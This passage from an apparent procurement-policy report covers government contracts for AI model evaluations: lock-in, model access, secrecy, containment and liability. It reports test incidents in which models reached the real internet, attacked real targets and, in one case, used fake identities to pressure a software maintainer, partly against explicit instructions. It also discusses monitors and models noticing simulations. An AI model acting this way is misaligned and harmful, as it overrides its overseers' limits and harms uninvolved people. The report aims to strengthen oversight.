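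The AI Office planned an online workshop on these requirements for July 2026. The European Commission said it would choose participants for their experience in evaluating models or their record in AI governance. Many of them will have to meet the requirements they helped to shape, so the AI Office should weigh their advice on independence more cautiously than their advice on technical skills. It would be odd for the Commission to hold the independent experts it can appoint to a looser standard than the ones developers hire.

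Developers can also influence an audit by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators who work inside a developer keep editorial control, and that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

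Audits will create a new kind of conflict of interest for government buyers. The Financial Regulation's preamble warns against letting an auditor audit accounts that it has previously certified. A firm would be in a similar position if it approved a developer's safety practices and a ministry later asked it whether that developer's safeguards work. The buyer should ask bidders for a list of their audit clients. It should also require notice before they take on a new one, because developers may sign many audit contracts after the tender has closed.

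## Test ownership, model access and dependence on one supplier

A government can choose a good evaluator in a fair competition and still be locked in three years later, meaning that changing supplier has become so costly or risky that competition no longer works. The government also depends on the developer, which usually decides who can test its model and how closely.

### How lock-in builds up

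The hypothetical buyer of cyber-offence evaluations could become locked in without making any obvious mistake:

| Year | What happens | What a rival then lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The evaluator writes 40 private tasks and the software that runs and marks them | The tasks and the software |
| 2028 | Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the buyer bases its thresholds on their results | Human scores to set beside a model's |
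| 2029 | The buyer has results for a dozen models, some of which developers have withdrawn | Any way to test the withdrawn models |
| 2030 | The contract ends, and the buyer wants new results that it can compare with the old ones | Much chance of winning |

A rival bidding in 2030 would have to write its own test suite, for about €350,000 on the earlier figures, and pay people to attempt the tasks, for about €96,000. Spread over 12 model tests, these costs would add about €37,000 to the €40,000 price of each. The first evaluator could therefore raise its price to €70,000 per test and still win, and the buyer would pay €360,000 more over the next contract.

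The European Commission has some protection against this, because its new tests are private to it and the shared interface for agent tests is a separate lot. The contract terms still matter, because keeping a test private doesn't settle who owns it or who may change it. A common interface should make it easier to replace the contractor for any one risk, but all the contractors would then depend on whoever runs it.

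### Exclusivity that the buyer created

A locked-in buyer will be tempted to renew by direct award, arguing that only one supplier has the rights to the tests. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that option in January 2025, in case C-578/23. The dispute went back to 1992, when the Czech finance ministry hired IBM to build an information system for the tax authorities, according to Lexgo's *Contracting authorities must actively avoid lock-in with IT suppliers* (2025). In 2016 the tax administration gave IBM more work on the system without a competition.

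The CJEU ruled in *Česká republika* (2025) that a buyer can't rely on exclusive rights to justify a direct award if it is responsible for the exclusivity. To decide whether it is, a court looks at the original contract and everything relevant that happened between it and the later award, including whether the buyer had an economically reasonable way to end the exclusivity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains in *Vendor lock-in is no carte blanche for a direct award* that a buyer can be responsible through inaction as well as action, even if it didn't intend the result.

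Suppose a buyer leaves all the rights with its evaluator in 2027, turns down a €50,000 licence in 2028, and claims in 2030 that nobody else can do the work. The claim would probably fail, because the buyer passed up a reasonable way to avoid depending on that evaluator. The buyer would have a much better case if it had asked for a licence every year, been refused, and recorded what a replacement would cost.

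The judgment concerned the EU's 2004 directive, but Taylor Wessing considers the present Article 32 virtually identical on this point. The preamble to the 2014 Directive rules out exclusivity that the buyer created "with a view to" the later purchase. A careless buyer might still argue that it had no such plan, but that argument is a weak basis for a three-year programme.

British courts don't have to follow the ruling, and UK law is more permissive. Under Schedule 5 to the Procurement Act 2023, a buyer can make a direct award to its existing supplier if changing supplier would lead to incompatible services and disproportionate technical difficulties. A department could argue that scores from two evaluators are incompatible. The similar EU exception covers goods but not services.

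### A small continuity award

In June 2026 DSIT awarded Avella Security a short-term contract for continued security and programme support at the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT said the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery to maintain programme outputs".

This was support work rather than testing, and a short extension may have been sensible. But a buyer could give the same reason for extending almost any evaluation contract, since a gap in testing is always unwelcome. A buyer can become locked in to one supplier through a series of such awards, even if each is small and reasonable.

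The buyer's best defence is to start the next procurement early. An open procedure takes about three and a half months at the typical EU pace, but the AI Office took about six. Allowing for the longer time and a three-month overlap between the old and new evaluators, the buyer should publish its notice around nine months before the current contract ends. The buyer can't keep the old contract open by withholding the final payment, because the Court of Justice has ruled out this practice, which DeBandt describes as an avoidance technique.

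### Remedies and what they cost

Preventing lock-in costs least before the contract is signed, while several bidders are still competing for it. The costs below are rough estimates for the €1.5 million contract.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the new tests | About €88,000 | Excludes tools the evaluator already had |
| Broad licence | Less than ownership | Needs careful wording |
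| Open-source framework | Little, if specified at the start | Covers the software, not the tasks |
| Handover rehearsal | €12,000 | Quickly goes out of date |
| Escrow | A few thousand euros a year | The stored copy may not work |
| Overlapping contracts | €80,000 | Two models may be too few |
| Second evaluator with its own suite | €500,000 | Leaves little for testing |

The ownership figure assumes, as in the pre-commercial procurement example, that evaluators charge a quarter less when they keep the rights. Most buyers don't need to own the tests. They need to be able to give them to another firm, and a licence can do that:

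> The buyer, and any contractor working for it, may copy, run and change the tasks, the software and the human results to test AI models, without time limit or further payment. The evaluator may license them to other governments, but not to AI developers.

The clause should list any tools the evaluator brought, because a suite that only runs on the evaluator's own software is of little use to anyone else. The people who attempt the tasks also have to agree at the outset that a later contractor may use their results, because it could be impossible to ask them three years later.

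Open-source frameworks solve much of the software problem. If the evaluator writes its tasks for Inspect, AISI's testing software, a successor can run them with tools it probably already knows. Governments are also starting to agree on methods. In July 2026 an international network of ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators that follow common guidance should be easier to replace.

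In a handover rehearsal, the buyer asks another firm to rerun five tasks using only the written instructions. This takes ten days' work, costs €12,000 and quickly shows which steps the instructions leave out. In escrow, an independent agent keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the evaluator closes or is bought by a developer. Escrow adds little if the buyer already has a working copy, and is most useful for tools that the evaluator won't otherwise hand over. Tests about weapons are better kept in a government's own secure store than with a commercial agent.

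When contracts overlap, the old and new evaluators test the same two models, and the buyer compares the scores. If each evaluator makes 400 attempts on one model, their scores could differ by about seven percentage points by chance, so a larger gap probably reflects a difference in method. The buyer can then adjust its old results or at least stop comparing them with the new ones.

A second evaluator with a separate suite would cost €350,000 for the suite and €150,000 for its annual reviews, leaving €500,000 for work orders. That is enough for 12 model tests but no red-teaming. A small buyer would do better to own one suite and have two evaluators take turns running it. They would share the suite's blind spots, but neither could impose its terms on the buyer.

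### When one supplier fails

Depending on one evaluator is risky even if its prices stay low. In July 2026 Irregular, a security firm, told OpenAI that a badly configured test environment had let models reach the public internet, and that one model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations and found related incidents with other developers' models. DSIT hired Irregular by direct award in 2024, when it was called Pattern Labs.

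*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents involving Anthropic's models, all in environments built by one evaluation partner. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A fault at a popular supplier can therefore affect several developers' tests at once and go unnoticed for months. A government that relies on the same supplier would also be unable to run its tests while the supplier made repairs. The government should also require its evaluator to keep full logs for at least two years so that investigators can search them when a fault comes to light.

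### Secret tests and outside checks

Private tests stay out of models' training data, which is why the institute had experts write ten of its own cyber challenges for its early work (AISI 2024). But private tests are hard to check, because rival evaluators can't point out that a task has two right answers or that the marking program rejects a correct one. The firm that wrote the test has little reason to look for such errors.

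Test questions also become less secret with use, because an evaluator usually runs the model on the developer's computers, where the developer receives every question. The access agreement should forbid the developer from storing, reading or training on the questions, but the buyer will find it hard to confirm that the developer has complied.

The buyer can get some outside checking of its test tasks while keeping the current ones secret. The yearly review in the hypothetical contract replaces up to 12 of the 40 tasks, and the buyer could publish the retired ones with the models' full answers. Rival evaluators could then judge the quality of the tasks, though a year late. The buyer could also pay another evaluator to inspect the current tasks on government computers under a confidentiality agreement. At one day per task, checking all 40 would cost €48,000, and a random ten would cost €12,000.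 For biological tests, even the retired questions may be too dangerous to publish, which would leave inspection as the only option.

### Getting access to the model

A contract with an evaluator doesn't give the buyer a right to access the model. If the developer refuses access, the buyer may be able to test only the public product, even with a private test suite and a team of specialists.

In the UK, the AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to the news site CTech. The institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them. Even so, it was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the model's protections against cyber misuse turned off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

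Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself when that information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Office can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

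| | Voluntary agreement | AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any government the developer trusts | The AI Office |
| When | Often before release | Mainly once the model is on the EU market |
| If the developer refuses | No remedy | Fine |
| Typical tone | Cooperative, and the developer can withdraw | Formal, with reasons and deadlines |

The Office's contractors don't automatically share its powers. The Commission can appoint experts to carry out an Article 92 evaluation, but they must be independent of any AI developer. A firm could therefore win an evaluation lot and still be unsuitable for a compulsory evaluation because of its other clients. The Office should check this when it awards the lot, so that it doesn't discover a conflict during a formal investigation. A national ministry has none of these powers over general-purpose models and would have to ask the Commission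 to use its own.

Access to a developer's models can stop at short notice, even when relations are good. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July 2026 incidents and had resumed them by the end of August. Two idle specialists would cost the hypothetical buyer €48,000 for one month, more than a whole model test. The contract should let the buyer move them to other work during a pause, such as writing new tasks or testing models that anyone can download.

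Those downloadable models are a useful fallback because nobody can withdraw them. The institute found that the leading ones perform about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI). A buyer without access to closed models could still test the downloadable ones and learn, some months late, roughly what the closed models could do.

It is safer if the buyer negotiates model access itself and passes it on to the winning evaluator. Leaving access to bidders saves effort, but it lets developers decide who can compete, since a developer could refuse any evaluator that had embarrassed it.

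### Kinds of access

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary account to an office inside the company:

| What the evaluator gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | How the model behaves with its safeguards on |
| The model with safeguards off | What the model can do at full strength |
| The model's full reasoning | Why it acted, and whether it thought it was in a test |
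| Permission to train it further | Whether it is hiding abilities |
| Internal models, data and staff | How the company uses its models and manages the risks |

The level of model access determines which conclusions the buyer can draw. An evaluator who can use only the public product can't say much about what a thief could do after stealing the model and removing its safeguards. The agreement should therefore list the levels of access, with a date for each, and the evaluator should state in its report which levels it received.

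METR has had some of the deepest access of any outsider. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that it examined internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. Later that year, its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

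In return, Anthropic could redact what METR published. Anthropic said it redacted heavily to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow that range because they can't see the best evidence.

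METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Terms like these could be good enough for a ministry that wants an informed opinion, but a regulator can't order a developer to restrict a model based on evidence it has never seen and can't show to a judge. So the regulator's contract should entitle it to the full report, under strict secrecy, and allow redactions only in the public version.

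### Secrecy, staff checks and publication

An evaluation involves the developer's confidential information, the buyer's secret test questions, and findings that could help an attacker. A single confidentiality clause for all three tends to be too strict for some and too loose for others.

When Anthropic and the AISI investigated the July incident together, a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, also say that the AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. A buyer can write the same arrangement into a contract. The contract should name a third party that may see the full material in a dispute, because neither the evaluator nor the developer is a neutral judge of what needs to stay secret.

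For hazardous findings, the evaluator could split its report into a main part that officials can circulate and an annex that stays on a secure system. The contract also has to specify what happens to dangerous material when the work ends. Deleting everything is safest, but it would destroy logs that a later investigation might need and tests that a new evaluator would take over. Giving the buyer the only copy preserves both, provided the buyer can store it securely.

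Some work requires staff with security clearance. In the UK, people can't apply for clearance themselves, so the buyer has to sponsor them, and checks can take months. The usual residence requirements also make it harder to clear foreign specialists. A buyer that demands clearance for the whole team at the bidding stage will mostly get bids from defence contractors. It could instead require clearance only for people who will see the hazardous annex, so the rest of the team can start straight away.

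METR has the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions and how they affect its findings, which is a reasonable minimum for publication terms. The contract could also give the developer 20 working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. Without a deadline, a developer can suppress a report by never finishing its review.

### The July 2026 test

AISI's experience in July 2026 changed what buyers need to ask for on containment. The institute was testing seven models on simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, models acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake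 identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute then stopped the runs within about an hour.

The institute blamed the model's persistence, but also faulty instructions that made some tasks look impossible to solve as intended, a lack of live monitoring, and a failure to tell the models how they could use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives similar facts and reports that nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's model were affected. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

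Better instructions would not have been enough to prevent the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the test in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked when they added information that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. When they added an explicit section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. A contract that relies on the evaluator's prompts to keep a model within bounds is therefore inadequate.

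### Containment terms

Developers have begun to set testing terms themselves. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a test environment with no internet access by default. Before the test, the evaluator should check that each task has a solution and have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside that scope.

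A buyer should write at least this much into its own contract, since an evaluator that falls short may lose access to the model. The buyer can also cite official guidance, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which advises testers to practise emergency shutdowns, use credentials that expire quickly and avoid relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. If the extra checks take three days per test, they add €3,600, or 9%, to a €40,000 price. A buyer that doesn't budget for these checks will get either fewer days of elicitation or weaker containment.

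Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers inadequate monitoring the common failure in the recent incidents. He told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring also reduces a test's realism less than other safeguards do. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer, but the result may understate the danger because real attackers have that access.

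Replacing the outside world with a simulation also has a drawback, because the model may notice it. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra this way, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than its predecessors. But in the replays of the July test, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the main results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The buyer should decide how much realism each work order needs and approve any internet access in writing.

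AISI paused its own highest-risk tests and resumed most of its work by the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A commercial evaluator might not survive two months without income, which gives it a reason to play down an incident. The buyer could offset this incentive by paying a reduced rate during any pause that the evaluator reports promptly.

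The contract also needs a deadline for reporting problems. The AISI found the problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A limit of a day or two would be better for telling the buyer and the developer, and anyone under attack should be told immediately.

### Who pays for damage

If a model under test damages somebody's systems, the victim can make a claim whatever the buyer and evaluator have agreed. Their contract only decides who bears the cost in the end. In one of the two British-linked cases from July, the AISI itself chose to turn on internet access, so a contractor that had followed such an instruction should not have to pay. In the other, Irregular allowed the access by mistake in its own set-up, so the evaluator should pay, at least up to a limit.

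A limit on liability is important for small evaluators. A non-profit with an income of €800,000 can't accept liability for the full €1.5 million value of the contract, and its insurer may refuse to cover deliberate hacking tests. One workable split is to make the evaluator liable for up to a year's fees, about €500,000, if it breaks the containment rules. The government would cover any damage above that, and all the damage if the evaluator followed the rules. The government would be taking on a risk it can't easily price, but it is also the party that wants the dangerous test done.

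Developers will probably try to exclude their liability in the access agreement, although the model's behaviour depends partly on how they trained it. A buyer has little leverage to prevent this when access is voluntary, but it can at least ask developers to disclose any similar behaviour they have already seen, so that the evaluator can prepare.

Before July 2026, an evaluator could plausibly say that nobody expected a model to attack strangers to pass a test. Several public reports have since described such behaviour, so a court is likely to treat it as foreseeable, and an evaluator that leaves a test unmonitored will have little defence.
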